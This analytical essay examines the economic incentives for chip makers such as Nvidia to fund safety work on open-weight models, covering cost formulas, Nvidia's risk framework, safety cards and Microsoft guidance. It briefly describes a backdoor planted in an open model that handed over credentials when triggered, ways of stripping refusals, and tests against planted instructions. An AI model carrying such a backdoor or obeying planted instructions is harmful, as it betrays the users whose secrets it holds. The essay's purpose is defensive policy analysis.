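Supporters of open weights rely most on an analogy with open-source software. Much of the internet runs on code that anyone can read, and many strangers looking for flaws will find some that its developers missed. Huang adds that a world dependent on one model would have "one single point of attack".

Amodei calls the analogy a "red herring". Fortune (2025) reports that he thinks large language models are too opaque for it to hold. A programmer can read source code and see what it will do, but nobody can do that with billions of weights.

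He is right about reading, but researchers can study a model in other ways. With the weights, they can run it millions of times without permission, measure what happens inside it and retrain it to see which safeguards survive. Developers of closed models usually do not allow all of this. Access to the training data also helps. Nvidia, which publishes its own, describes a model that nobody can reproduce as "just a licensed black box". Many of the open models that the July letter defends fit that description.

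The difficulty of repairing models weakens the analogy with open-source software more than their opacity does. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, volunteers write a patch and most users install it, because the flaw endangers them. A model that gives good advice on making malware does not endanger the person running it. Honest users may switch to a safer version, while criminals keep the old one. Outside scrutiny therefore works well for fixing faults that users want gone, but poorly for removing abilities that some users want to keep.

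Nvidia's favorite example, the attack on Hugging Face, has the same difficulty. The closed models' refusals did real damage there, and the staff used GLM to analyze more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. But GLM helped because it did not refuse, which is also what an attacker wants. Futurum Group adds that running such a model takes computing power and skill that Hugging Face has but most corporate security teams lack.

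None of this gives Nvidia a reason to do more of its own testing. If thousands of outsiders will examine a model for free, a company might reasonably test less itself. Openness helps most when outsiders get the model before the public does, while the developer can still decide not to release it.

### Safety tools that need chips

Safety work uses computing power, which Nvidia sells. Every filter and every test before release adds processing. Huang told Klein that the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold. He also said on Joe Rogan's podcast that new computing power was going into accuracy, grounding and control, according to eWeek's *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*.

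Nvidia has started to build products around this. One is NemoClaw, free software for running AI assistants, which combines open models such as Nemotron with OpenShell's restrictions. Nvidia promotes it for use in the cloud and on its own RTX personal computers and DGX Spark. In September 2026, Nvidia launched an agent safety platform that pairs containment software with independent monitoring in hardware (Bosch, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI*). A software company could easily copy the containment software, but the hardware monitoring gives customers a reason to buy equipment.

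A chip maker can earn money from safety by selling containment, so critics go too far if they say it earns nothing. Containment also protects outsiders, since an agent that cannot leave its sandbox cannot break into a stranger's network. But a criminal has no reason to install containment tools, and selling them gives Nvidia no reason to spend money on teaching Nemotron to refuse dangerous requests. That training is the only one of these protections that reaches the criminal's computer, though he can remove it.

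### What this view predicts

If these incentives are strong enough, we should see chip makers and cloud companies test their free models for dangerous capabilities about as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and independent testers should find that the models refuse harmful requests about as well. These companies should also be more willing than model sellers to delay releases, because they lose less by waiting. We should see Nvidia fix the faults that outsiders report in one version of Nemotron before it releases the next, and keep its safety tools up to date as long as they help sell hardware.

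The view that selling chips or cloud services gives companies reason to make models safe predicts less safety investment from Meta. Advertisers do not run Llama, and their regulators do not ask how it was tested, so Meta lacks the business buyers who, on this view, give Nvidia and Microsoft a reason to be careful. McGraw Hill's account of Meta's motives focuses on influence over technical standards and free improvements from outside developers. If Meta's open models prove as safe as Nvidia's, business buyers are probably not the reason companies make their models safe.

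## What safety work costs and who gains from it

Critics of free models expect companies to do too little safety work because outsiders bear most of the harm, while defenders expect them to do more because business customers want well-behaved models. Both incentives can affect the same company.

### A formula for safety spending

Suppose a developer is about to give a model away and must decide how much to spend on safety. Call that amount s. The decision affects two other sums of money:

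- **Profit on the complement, mD(s).** D is the quantity of chips, cloud computing or advertising that the developer sells because the model exists, and m is the profit on each unit.
- **Harm that comes back to the developer, LH(s).** H is the expected harm, meaning the cost of everything that might go wrong, weighted by how likely it is. L is the share that the developer ends up paying, through lawsuits, fines or customers who leave after an accident.

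The developer chooses s to maximize mD(s) − LH(s) − s. L has the same role as χ in Commey's formula, but here the developer can also spend money to reduce the harm.

To find the best s, think about one more dollar of safety work. It changes the profit on the complement by mD′(s), where the prime mark means "the change per extra dollar". It also changes expected harm by H′(s), a negative number, so the developer's own share of the harm falls by −LH′(s). If each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, the developer should keep spending until the two effects together are worth exactly one dollar:

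mD′(s) − LH′(s) = 1

If safety work has no effect on sales, society would want spending to continue until the last dollar prevents one dollar of harm, whoever bears it. This is the point where −H′(s) = 1, with H(s) the total harm when the developer spends s on safety. A developer that bears a share L of the harm stops when the last dollar prevents 1/L dollars of harm, so it spends too little whenever L is below 1. At L = 0.2, it turns down any measure that prevents less than five dollars of harm per dollar spent.

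When safety work changes sales, the extra profit may or may not be a gain to society. If it is, it counts in both society's calculation and the developer's, so the developer still underspends whenever L is below 1. But if the developer only takes business from rivals, society gains nothing from the extra profit. The developer then underspends only while mD′ is less than 1 − L, so customers' demand for safety can make up for weak liability.

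The margin m multiplies D′, so a higher margin increases the effect of safety on profit, whether safety raises or lowers sales. A company that makes a high profit on each chip gains a lot from safety work that attracts buyers and loses a lot from safety work that annoys them, so its margin alone doesn't determine how careful it will be.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that L = 0.2 and that expected harm is H = $100 million × e^(−0.1s), where s is safety spending in millions of dollars. Expected harm is $100 million if the developer spends nothing on safety, and each further million of spending removes about a tenth of what remains.

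If safety work doesn't affect sales, the developer's condition is 0.2 × 10 × e^(−0.1s) = 1, which gives s = 10 × ln 2, or $6.9 million. Society's condition is 10 × e^(−0.1s) = 1, which gives s = 10 × ln 10, or $23.0 million. The table adds two cases in which safety work affects sales. Its last column leaves out profit on the complement.

| Case | Safety spending ($ million) | Expected harm that remains ($ million) | Spending plus harm ($ million) |
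|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society, with no effect on sales | 23.0 | 10 | 33.0 |
| Developer gains 50 cents of complement profit per safety dollar | 13.9 | 25 | 38.9 |
| No effect on the developer's sales | 6.9 | 50 | 56.9 |
| Developer loses 50 cents of complement profit per safety dollar | 2.9 | 75 | 77.9 |

A profit of 50 cents from each safety dollar raises spending as much as doubling L to 0.4. For spending to reach $23.0 million without any change in L, the developer would have to gain 80 cents of profit from each safety dollar. If safety spending had no effect on sales and L were below 0.1, the developer would spend nothing, because the first dollar prevents about ten dollars of harm, of which less than one dollar would have fallen on the developer.

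One company can be in several rows of the table. Banks notice when a model leaks account details, so fixing leaks may bring in sales. Refusing questions about viruses may lose a few sales, because some of the askers are legitimate biologists. If each problem had the costs in the example, the company would spend almost five times as much on leaks ($13.9 million) as on virus questions ($2.9 million).

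Publishing the weights makes this worse. If people who strip out a model's refusals caused 60 percent of the harm, training the model to refuse could reduce only the other 40 percent. Spending $13.9 million on that training would still be best for society, but at L = 0.2 the developer would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it only 80 cents. This applies to OpenAI's free models as much as to Nvidia's, unless OpenAI has a higher L.

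### Harm to strangers and harm to customers

The legal economist Shavell (2002) works through a similar choice in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*. An accident that costs 100 has a 15 percent chance of happening if nobody takes care. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10 percent, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 percent. The cost of care plus the expected loss comes to 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so moderate care is best. A person who always pays for accidents in full would choose it, but one who never pays would take no care. A person who pays a fifth of the loss on average (L = 0.2) would also take none, because their expected total would be 3 without care and 5 with moderate care.

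That result assumes that the injurer pays the same share of the harm no matter how careful it was. Courts more often use a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court's standard. Shavell shows that this rule can produce the right level of care even though careful injurers pay nothing, because falling just short of the standard is so expensive. But the court has to know what counts as good care, which is difficult for a technology whose tests change every few months.

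A negligence rule also doesn't limit how much of a risky product people use. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 12 to make carefully and still causes expected harm of 3 to strangers. Its price is 12, so a customer who values it at 13 buys it, although it costs society 15. A rule that made the company pay for all harm would raise the price to 15 and stop the sale. A free model has no price to raise, so people will download it even when they have little use for it.

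The analysis changes when the victims are the company's own customers. Suppose a water heater costs 10 to make carelessly and 12 to make carefully, and the expected damage to its owner is 9 if it is made carelessly and 3 if it is made carefully. A buyer who knows the risks compares 19 with 15 and chooses the careful maker, even if no court would award damages. In the formula, this is the effect of mD′. Defenders of chip makers rely on this mechanism when they mention banks, but it works only for harm that buyers suffer themselves and know about in advance.

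How much a developer pays for harm to strangers depends heavily on whether the victims can find it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) shows that if an injurer pays only with probability q, courts can restore the incentive to take care by multiplying damages by 1/q. If victims of a modified open model traced it to its developer one time in five, damages would have to be five times the harm. That remedy fails for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the harm from a pandemic, even without the multiplier. L is therefore probably lowest for the kinds of harm that worry safety researchers most.

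### Four kinds of company compared

None of these companies publishes its m, D or L for a free model, so the entries below are judgments based on what each kind of company sells.

| Company | Profit on the complement (m) | Sales that a free model brings in (D) | Share of harm that comes back (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | High | Large in total, but hard to link to one model | Low for misuse by strangers, higher for faults that hurt business buyers |
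| Cloud company | Moderate | Direct when customers rent machines to run the model | Moderate for hosted copies, low for downloads |
| Ad-funded company | High | Close to zero for downloads | Low to moderate, mostly through public anger and regulators |
| Model seller | High if it can keep charging for access | Small, or negative if the free model replaces paid use | Highest, because a scandal also hurts the paid models |

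The chip maker's high margin matters less than it seems, because D′ is probably small. A bank that finds Nemotron unsafe can switch to Qwen and still use Nvidia's chips. Nvidia loses the sale only if the bank gives up on AI, delays its project or moves to different hardware. Nvidia therefore has a stronger reason to make AI in general look safe than to make Nemotron safer than its competitors. This is consistent with the fact that Nvidia publishes safety tools that work with any company's models.

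Nvidia would also struggle to find out whether safety work helps its sales. In the invented example, the safety spending that would be best for society is $23.0 million, or about 0.02 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for the quarter to October 2026. A rise in sales of that size would pay for much of the work, and a fall would double its cost, but nobody could detect either in the accounts. Nvidia's managers have to rely on their beliefs about customers, so the opinions of people like Jensen Huang matter more than they would at a company that could measure the effect.

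A cloud company's sales are tied more closely to its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Alibaba gives away Qwen's weights but charges businesses to host and run Qwen on its cloud. A business that distrusts Qwen may take its hosting elsewhere, so safety work on the hosted version can bring in money. If the downloadable version uses the same weights, it also gets much of that work, but not the filters on the hosted service.

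For an ad-funded company, mD′ is close to zero when people download the model, so safety spending depends almost entirely on L. Meta's incentives change when it puts a model into its own apps, where a harmful answer can drive away people who would have seen ads. Xu and colleagues note that Meta launched Muse Spark in its own apps and through a paid interface. The formula predicts more safety work on such a model than on weights Meta gives away.

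A company that sells models has no obvious sales reason to make a free model safe, since the free model may take customers from its paid ones. Its main reason to do safety work is L, which may explain why OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for testing. But L is the hardest of the three quantities to observe, and nobody has estimated it for OpenAI or Nvidia.

### Developers and the businesses that adapt their models

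The formula counts only the developer's safety work, but a bank or software firm usually adapts a model before using it and may fix some of its faults. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyzes this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue, the developer builds the model, and then the specialist improves it. In one example, the developer brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue is also 25 and the developer gets 80 percent, it receives 20. Some specialists improve the model, some sell it unchanged, and others decide not to use it.

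Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, apply the same idea to safety. In their simplest version, the developer's payoff is

δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

where β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches, β₁ is the final level after the specialist's work, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue and c₀ determines how expensive safety is. Without regulation, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the developer has done. The developer's best choice is therefore β₀ = δr/(2c₀), which is proportional to its share of the revenue. A company that gives its model away has a share of zero and would do no safety work, unless complement sales or liability gave it another reason.

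Laufer and colleagues' main finding is that a weak safety standard for specialists alone can make the final product less safe. In an invented example, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1, which the developer and specialist split evenly, and both cost parameters are 0.5. Without a rule, the developer raises safety to 0.5 and the specialist raises it to 1.0. Now suppose the law requires specialists to reach 0.9. The specialist can do this at a small profit even if the developer does nothing. The developer therefore stops investing, because it saves all of its costs and loses little revenue, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The researchers also find that suitable standards for both companies can prevent this and even leave both better off.

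A rule for businesses that adapt a model could lead a cloud company that earns hosting fees from them to cut its own safety investment. The risk is smaller for a developer of free weights, which already has δ = 0 and would have no investment left to withdraw.

Tsoy reaches a similar conclusion about revenue but describes competition in more detail. In this account, one developer serves several competing firms, and only the firms lose money when the model makes a mistake. The developer still has a reason to prevent mistakes because it can negotiate higher fees for a safer model. If it charges no fees, that reason disappears. The firms then do more safety training themselves, but each has to repeat work that the developer could have done once for all of them.

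Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each wants lower costs than its rivals. But stronger competition also reduces their profits, which can lower total investment. Tsoy finds no backfiring effect from a standard for the firms, and attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A regulator would want to know which account is more realistic before writing rules for adapters alone.

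Both analyses concern faults that reduce revenue or raise costs for someone in the supply chain, so they do not cover misuse that harms only people outside it.

### Economic theories of releasing the weights

In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) examine why a developer would open a model. They rank openness on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer that makes its model more open gives up revenue from access and receives an indirect benefit, which they describe as reputation. At full openness, the developer receives εα₁ and pays α₀, where α₀ is the model's original performance, α₁ is its performance after a specialist has improved it, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The cost covers documentation, release and the management of safety risks, and it rises with performance.

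Because ε cannot exceed 1, full openness is worthwhile for a developer only if specialists improve the model enough. Qiu and colleagues conclude that developers generally prefer to keep their better models closed, citing Google as an example. A chip maker's indirect benefit from openness could be much larger than a gain in reputation, and might exceed everything it could earn by selling access. A chip maker could therefore open a model that a model seller would keep closed. But this larger benefit doesn't depend on the model's safety, so it gives the company a reason to release the model but no added reason to make it safe.

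Xu and colleagues add a rival that arrives later. A business that uses a model learns how to adapt it, and that experience makes switching to the rival more costly. If the experience is worth little, the developer opens the model fully, charges a high fee while it can and lets the customer leave. If it is worth a moderate amount, the developer restricts openness to keep the customer. If it is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and opens the model more than in the second case, though not fully, because the customer will probably stay.

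The analysis does not cover safety spending, but it suggests how D′ might depend on time. A developer can earn back the cost of a good safety record if it expects to keep its customers for years, but not if it expects to lose them soon.

### What the work costs

The computing for safety training can be cheap. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) puts one training run on a Nemotron model at 27 hours of graphics processor time, or about $186. That figure excludes the cost of the people who designed the training and wrote the test questions.

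Filtering the data costs more, but it gives better protection against people who modify open models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology before training several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and in the fuller version they used a small AI model to select which of those to remove. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on dangerous biology, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

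The most compute-intensive version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter added 0.83 percent to the arithmetic needed for training. Its share of machine time was larger. It ran on 80 Nvidia H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18 percent of the 15,632 needed for one full training run. At roughly $7 per processor-hour, the rate implied by Scale AI's figures, the filtering would cost about $20,000. O'Brien and colleagues did all of the project's main training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000.

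A leading model costs far more to train, but the filter's share of that cost should stay small. For a hypothetical $100 million training run, 0.83 percent would be $830,000. O'Brien and colleagues think the share might fall for larger models. Losing useful data could cost a company more than running the filter. Their list of terms caught about 98 percent of the dangerous documents in a test, but when the test included ordinary web pages, fewer than half of the documents it flagged were dangerous. A company that used the list alone would discard a lot of harmless biology text, which might make its model less useful to pharmaceutical customers.

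Filtering can also fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research that found it ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, and warns that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run. Starting again would cost as much as the original run. A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example through a search tool.

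At L = 0.2, an $830,000 filter is worth its cost to the developer if it prevents at least $4.15 million of expected harm. That seems a low threshold for a capable model. A company that skips such a cheap measure either has a very low L, doubts that the filter works or believes that its model is not dangerous.

Testing by experts is harder to price. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* distinguishes automated tests, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and trials that measure whether the model helps people do better at a dangerous task. One automated test, VCT, has 322 questions written by virologists with doctorates. Writing them took scarce expertise. Any developer that obtains the test can run it again for little more than the price of computing, whereas expert attempts and trials need people every time.

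Amazon (2025) reports that it hired several outside companies for its Nova models, including ActiveFence, which has more than 150 specialists, and used separate experts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. One test of knowledge about hazardous materials had 1,810 prompts. The report gives no prices. As a rough illustration, twenty specialists working for two weeks at an invented rate of $150 an hour would cost $240,000. That is over a thousand times the computing bill for Scale AI's training run, and a trial with a control group could cost more.

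Staff probably account for most of a serious safety budget, since experts have to design tests, read results and decide what to do about them. Tests for hacking ability also need people who can build realistic networks for the model to attack. No company seems to have published what it spends on this work for a free model.

Delaying a release may cost more than all of the testing. Suppose a model would bring in $100 million of profit a year, another invented figure. A week's delay would cost about $1.9 million if that week's sales are lost for good, and much less if customers only buy a week later. A chip maker would probably lose less from the same delay than a company that sells models.

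Delay also has a benefit that the formula leaves out. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) treats opening a model as irreversible. A company that keeps its model closed for another period earns money from access and can still open it later. The same reasoning applies to safety, since a company gains more by waiting for test results when it knows less about what its model can do.

### Safety budgets

None of the companies discussed here appears to disclose an annual budget for making its models safe. Company accounts usually combine such spending with research and development, and some of it is hard to separate. For example, training a model to follow instructions accurately makes it both more useful and safer, so reasonable estimates of safety spending could be very different.

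Companies can publish more detailed figures when they have to. Epoch AI took the research computing costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents for their Hong Kong share listings in January 2026. Companies could also report safety testing costs on a separate line, even if they disagreed about what to include.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because safety is central to its public image. In October it filed a prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before a planned sale of shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the company's $131 billion of cash on hand and about $800 billion of computing commitments among his main findings. He gives no such figure for safety, and criticizes Anthropic for playing down its willingness to bear real costs for it. Investors may punish a company for promising expensive caution, which would give even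 a careful model seller a reason to keep its safety budget vague.

A public promise is also weak evidence of spending. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for processors. Tech Brew later cited an estimate by *The New Yorker* that the team received 1 to 2 percent. The team did long-term research, so its budget is weak evidence of how thoroughly OpenAI tested any particular release. But OpenAI depends on selling models, which gives it a high L, and it still did not keep the promise.

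In place of the missing figures, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts the companies' publications to compare how much of their research concerns safety. Publications are easy to count, but the count leaves out careful testing whose results a company keeps private, and it includes papers that a company might ignore when it releases a model. It would be more useful to know how many hours experts spent testing each model, how much computing those tests used and how many days passed between the final result and the release. A company could publish all three without revealing how to misuse its model.

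## Safety testing at chip makers

Nvidia does not publish a safety budget, but it has published its rules for deciding how closely to examine a model. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) set them out in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which applies from August 2025.

The process has two stages. While engineers are still designing a product, a short preliminary assessment puts it in one of five model risk (MR) classes, from MR1 to MR5. In a more detailed assessment, the engineers then look for particular hazards, score each one and record what they did about it.

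### The five risk classes

The preliminary assessment covers a product's intended use, its capabilities and how far it acts without human approval. Each is given its own class, and the highest applies to the whole product.

| Class | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, translation | Only answers requests | Engineers document test results |
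| MR2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| MR3 | Healthcare, robotics, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers document results and safeguards, with periodic review |
| MR4 | Defense and security | Biometric identification, many distinct capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | The business unit's leader, after a detailed assessment |
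| MR5 | None listed | Many undefined capabilities | Autonomous agent without user approval | An independent committee, after a detailed assessment |

"Independent" seems to mean independent of the business unit, since the example that Simkin and colleagues give is Nvidia's own AI ethics committee.

Nemotron's place in this table is unclear. Nvidia (2026) describes Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the small model it released in August, as a general-purpose reasoning and chat model for developers who build agents and chatbots. A product with no intended industry is MR1 by use, and one that generates text is MR2 by capability, but one with a wide variety of undefined capabilities is MR5. The highest class applies, so Lightning seems to be MR5. Nvidia's safety page for Lightning doesn't give a class, so readers can't tell from it whether a committee had to approve the release or engineers only had to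 file their results.

Classifying products by use also works badly for a model that anyone may download. Simkin and colleagues explain that moving a product from transportation to defense would raise it from MR3 to MR4 and require approval from the business unit's leader. A defense agency that downloads Lightning makes that move without Nvidia's approval. The framework also lets engineers lower a model from MR5 to MR4 by testing it under defined conditions and then technically restricting it to those conditions. They can enforce such restrictions on a hosted service, but not when users run the weights on their own machines.

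### How Nvidia scores a hazard

In the detailed assessment, engineers calculate a score for each hazard:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 (very low probability) to 4 (high probability). The other four factors are each 0.5, 1 or 2, and higher is worse. For example, a permanent hazard scores 2 for duration and a transient one scores 0.5. A hidden fault scores 2 for detectability and an obvious one scores 0.5. The total ranges from 1 to 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

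The formula does not measure how many people a hazard hurts, or how badly. Simkin and colleagues use "severity" to mean duration plus speed of onset. A hazard with a very low probability, even a pandemic, therefore cannot score above 16. A shop's chatbot that often gives the wrong opening hours could score 18, because the mistake is frequent (4), intermittent (1), instantaneous (2), easy to detect (0.5) and uniform (1). Simkin and colleagues say that exact scores matter less than the comparison between hazards, but here the formula wrongly ranks the chatbot's mistake above a pandemic.

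One example of the method is a user who writes hostile prompts to make a model produce disinformation. This hazard scores 49 before controls and 5 after three are applied. Blocking toxic prompts makes the hazard rarer, and limiting how many requests a user can send slows its onset. An implicit watermark, a statistical pattern in the output that software can recognize, makes the disinformation easier to detect.

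No combination of values in Nvidia's table produces 49. Each bracket can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, so the highest possible scores below 64 are 48 and 40. The 49 is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier scale. One point makes no practical difference, but the error suggests that nobody checked the example against the table.

The three controls can lower the score from 48 to 5, but only if the prompt filter reduces frequency from high to very low. The example below gives one set of values that works and the scores that result when some of the controls are missing.

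| Controls in force | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) | 48 |
| Prompt filter, request limit and watermark | 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) | 5 |
| Prompt filter and watermark | 1 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) | 8 |
| Watermark only | 4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) | 32 |

The request limit stops working once a user downloads the model, because requests no longer pass through Nvidia's servers. The prompt filter and the software that watermarks answers as the model generates them are separate programs that users may leave out. The score would be 8 for a company that uses both, but would return to 48 for a propagandist who uses neither.

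Simkin and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that risk can be reduced in fewer ways when people can download a model. For the trial service on its website, Nvidia also counts controls such as recording use, limiting requests and restricting inputs and outputs. The final score of 5 is plausible for such a service, but not for a downloaded model.

### Nvidia's definition of a frontier model

Nvidia wrote in the framework that it was not developing frontier models at the time. It defines these as general-purpose models that are more capable than the most advanced existing models. Under that definition, Nemotron would not qualify even if it equaled the best closed model.

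The definition matters because several of Nvidia's strictest measures apply to frontier models. Engineers would stress-test such a model for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. At first, they would give only essential staff access to its weights. They would also limit what customers of Nvidia's fine-tuning service could do to the model, such as training it to refuse less.

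A definition based on rank suits closed models better than open ones, because an open model six months behind the leaders may still be the most capable one that a criminal can run without a filter.

The August 2025 text predates the whole Nemotron 3 generation, though Simkin and colleagues promised regular updates. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that Nvidia has released since then. On December 1, 2026, Nvidia also announced Nemotron 4 Super, for release in early 2027. The announcement promised "frontier accuracy" on agent tasks and described GR00T 2, a model for robots, as an open frontier model. Nvidia can use the word "frontier" in advertising and still hold that none of its models beats every other in existence. It would be safer to require tests for weapons and hacking on any model above a fixed level of ability, whatever competitors have released.

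### Tests on Nemotron models

A content-safety test measures how often a model answers requests it should refuse. A dangerous-capability test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, measures how much the model could help someone cause harm if it stopped refusing. Capability tests matter more for open-weight models, since users can remove the refusals. Nvidia's safety cards for two recent Nemotron models mostly describe content-safety tests.

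The more detailed card covers Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model that handles images and video as well as text. Nvidia required a score of at least 95 percent on AEGIS, a test with 13 categories of content, and no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors. Reviewers looked at every answer about suicide and self-harm. Nvidia ran its safety tests with the model's reasoning switched on and off, and checked whether the model refused too much. It also used Garak, the scanner that Simkin and colleagues describe as one of the highest priorities before a release. These steps fulfil some of what Nvidia promises in its framework, but the card doesn't give the scores.

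The safety page for Lightning is less detailed. Nvidia lists two datasets for evaluating content safety, one of them an internal set about minority sexuality, and again gives no scores. The page doesn't mention a test of whether Lightning could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Neither card mentions WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge that Simkin and colleagues list among the available benchmarks. Nvidia may have run such tests without listing them, but a customer who relies on the cards would learn nothing from those tests.

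Nvidia also used Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2 both to train a filter for removing harmful material from Lightning's training data and to evaluate the finished model. If the dataset doesn't cover some kind of harm, the filter and the evaluation may both miss it.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia largely reused the safety training data from Ultra to teach these models what to refuse. The company added examples about demographic bias and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics that have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Nvidia therefore put some effort into preventing the kind of misuse that business customers have little reason to pay to prevent. The report's opening chart compares Super with six other open models on skills such as coding, mathematics and reading long documents, but not on safety.

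Super differs from Ultra more in its skills than in its safety data. It scores 51.78 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, beating Ultra while using about 4.6 times fewer parameters at a time. In a controlled comparison, extra training on code repositories, bug reports and similar material raised its score on a test of long programming tasks from 6.4 to 10.4 percent. Repairing software and breaking into it take similar skills, so a hacking test on Ultra would not be enough to establish how dangerous Super is.

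Nvidia also publishes base versions of Super and Lightning, which have not been through the post-training that includes the safety data. Anyone who wants a Nemotron model without refusals can use one of these instead of removing the refusals themselves. The filter on the training data still offers some protection, but Nvidia describes it as a filter for harmful or illegal content, which doesn't cover ordinary virology papers. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues got their strong results by specifically removing dangerous biology.

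### The guidance Nvidia wrote with Microsoft

In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. The guidance sorts risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias) and 30 narrower types. Scovetta (2026), a security manager at Microsoft, announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Markovic (2026) gives a fuller account in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

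A business running an open model may have to supply the filters and monitoring that the provider of a closed model often handles. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, Nvidia's model card for one of its filter models, tells developers to do additional testing with data from their own use before they deploy an AI system.

The guidance recommends that businesses confirm where a model came from before they test how it behaves. They should check for a cryptographic signature, which shows whether the file matches the one the developer published, and record a missing signature as an unresolved risk. Markovic describes an experiment showing the danger, in which researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a small open model. When they ran the model in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, the trigger caused it to hand over the project's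 credentials.

The guidance also warns that compressing or fine-tuning a model can weaken its protections without reducing its performance. This warning applies to Nvidia's own products. Nvidia reports that the four-bit version of Super kept a median of 99.62 percent of the original's accuracy across 36 benchmarks, but high accuracy does not show that the compressed model still refuses the requests the original refused.

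The guidance is written for businesses and protects the public mainly through them. It should help job applicants whom an employer's model might treat unfairly, and people whose personal data a company's chatbot might leak. It also covers misuse, since a company does not want strangers to get bomb-making instructions from its website, but it does nothing to stop someone who downloads Nemotron for help building a bomb.

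The guidance also leaves thousands of businesses to repeat work that Nvidia could do once. Tsoy's model predicts this waste when a developer charges nothing for safety. Some of the repetition is unavoidable, because a hospital and a bank need different tests. But both need a model that resists requests for weapons, and Nvidia could test for that once.

### Model Risk Bench

Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia announced on December 1, 2026, turns the guidance into tools. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *助力AI管控* (2026) that it combines definitions of risks, tests for them and post-training methods that reduce them. A company can use it to choose a model, find its weaknesses, train the model to remove them and test it again. Cisco contributed models and tools for purposes including code security, personal data and tracing a model's origin.

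Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is developing a monitor with Nvidia. It would look for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity as the model runs. This could let a company intervene more precisely than refusals do, for example by stopping a dangerous task without blocking every question about chemistry. Like a filter, the monitor would protect only the systems where someone chooses to run it.

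Nvidia presents Model Risk Bench as a tool for enterprises, and companies can deploy the retrained models through NIM, Nvidia's packaged software for running AI. This fits the argument about business buyers, since the tools make customers more comfortable with open models and encourage them to use Nvidia's software.

Nvidia could make Model Risk Bench more useful to the public by running it on every Nemotron model before release and publishing the results on the model card. Customers could then compare models without testing each one themselves.

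### Scale AI's experiments

Scale AI published the most detailed results for Nemotron on the same day. It tested four risks from the joint guidance, choosing ones that open models handled badly or that had no public test, so the results show Nemotron's weak spots rather than its average performance. Each test paired requests a model should refuse with similar ones it should answer, because a model that refuses everything is useless.

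| Measure | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS risk score, thinking on (lower is better) | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| FORTRESS risk score, thinking off (lower is better) | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Harmless requests refused, thinking on | Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Requests for profiling declined | Bolt | 8% | 59% |
| Planted instructions ignored | Bolt | 47% | 93% |

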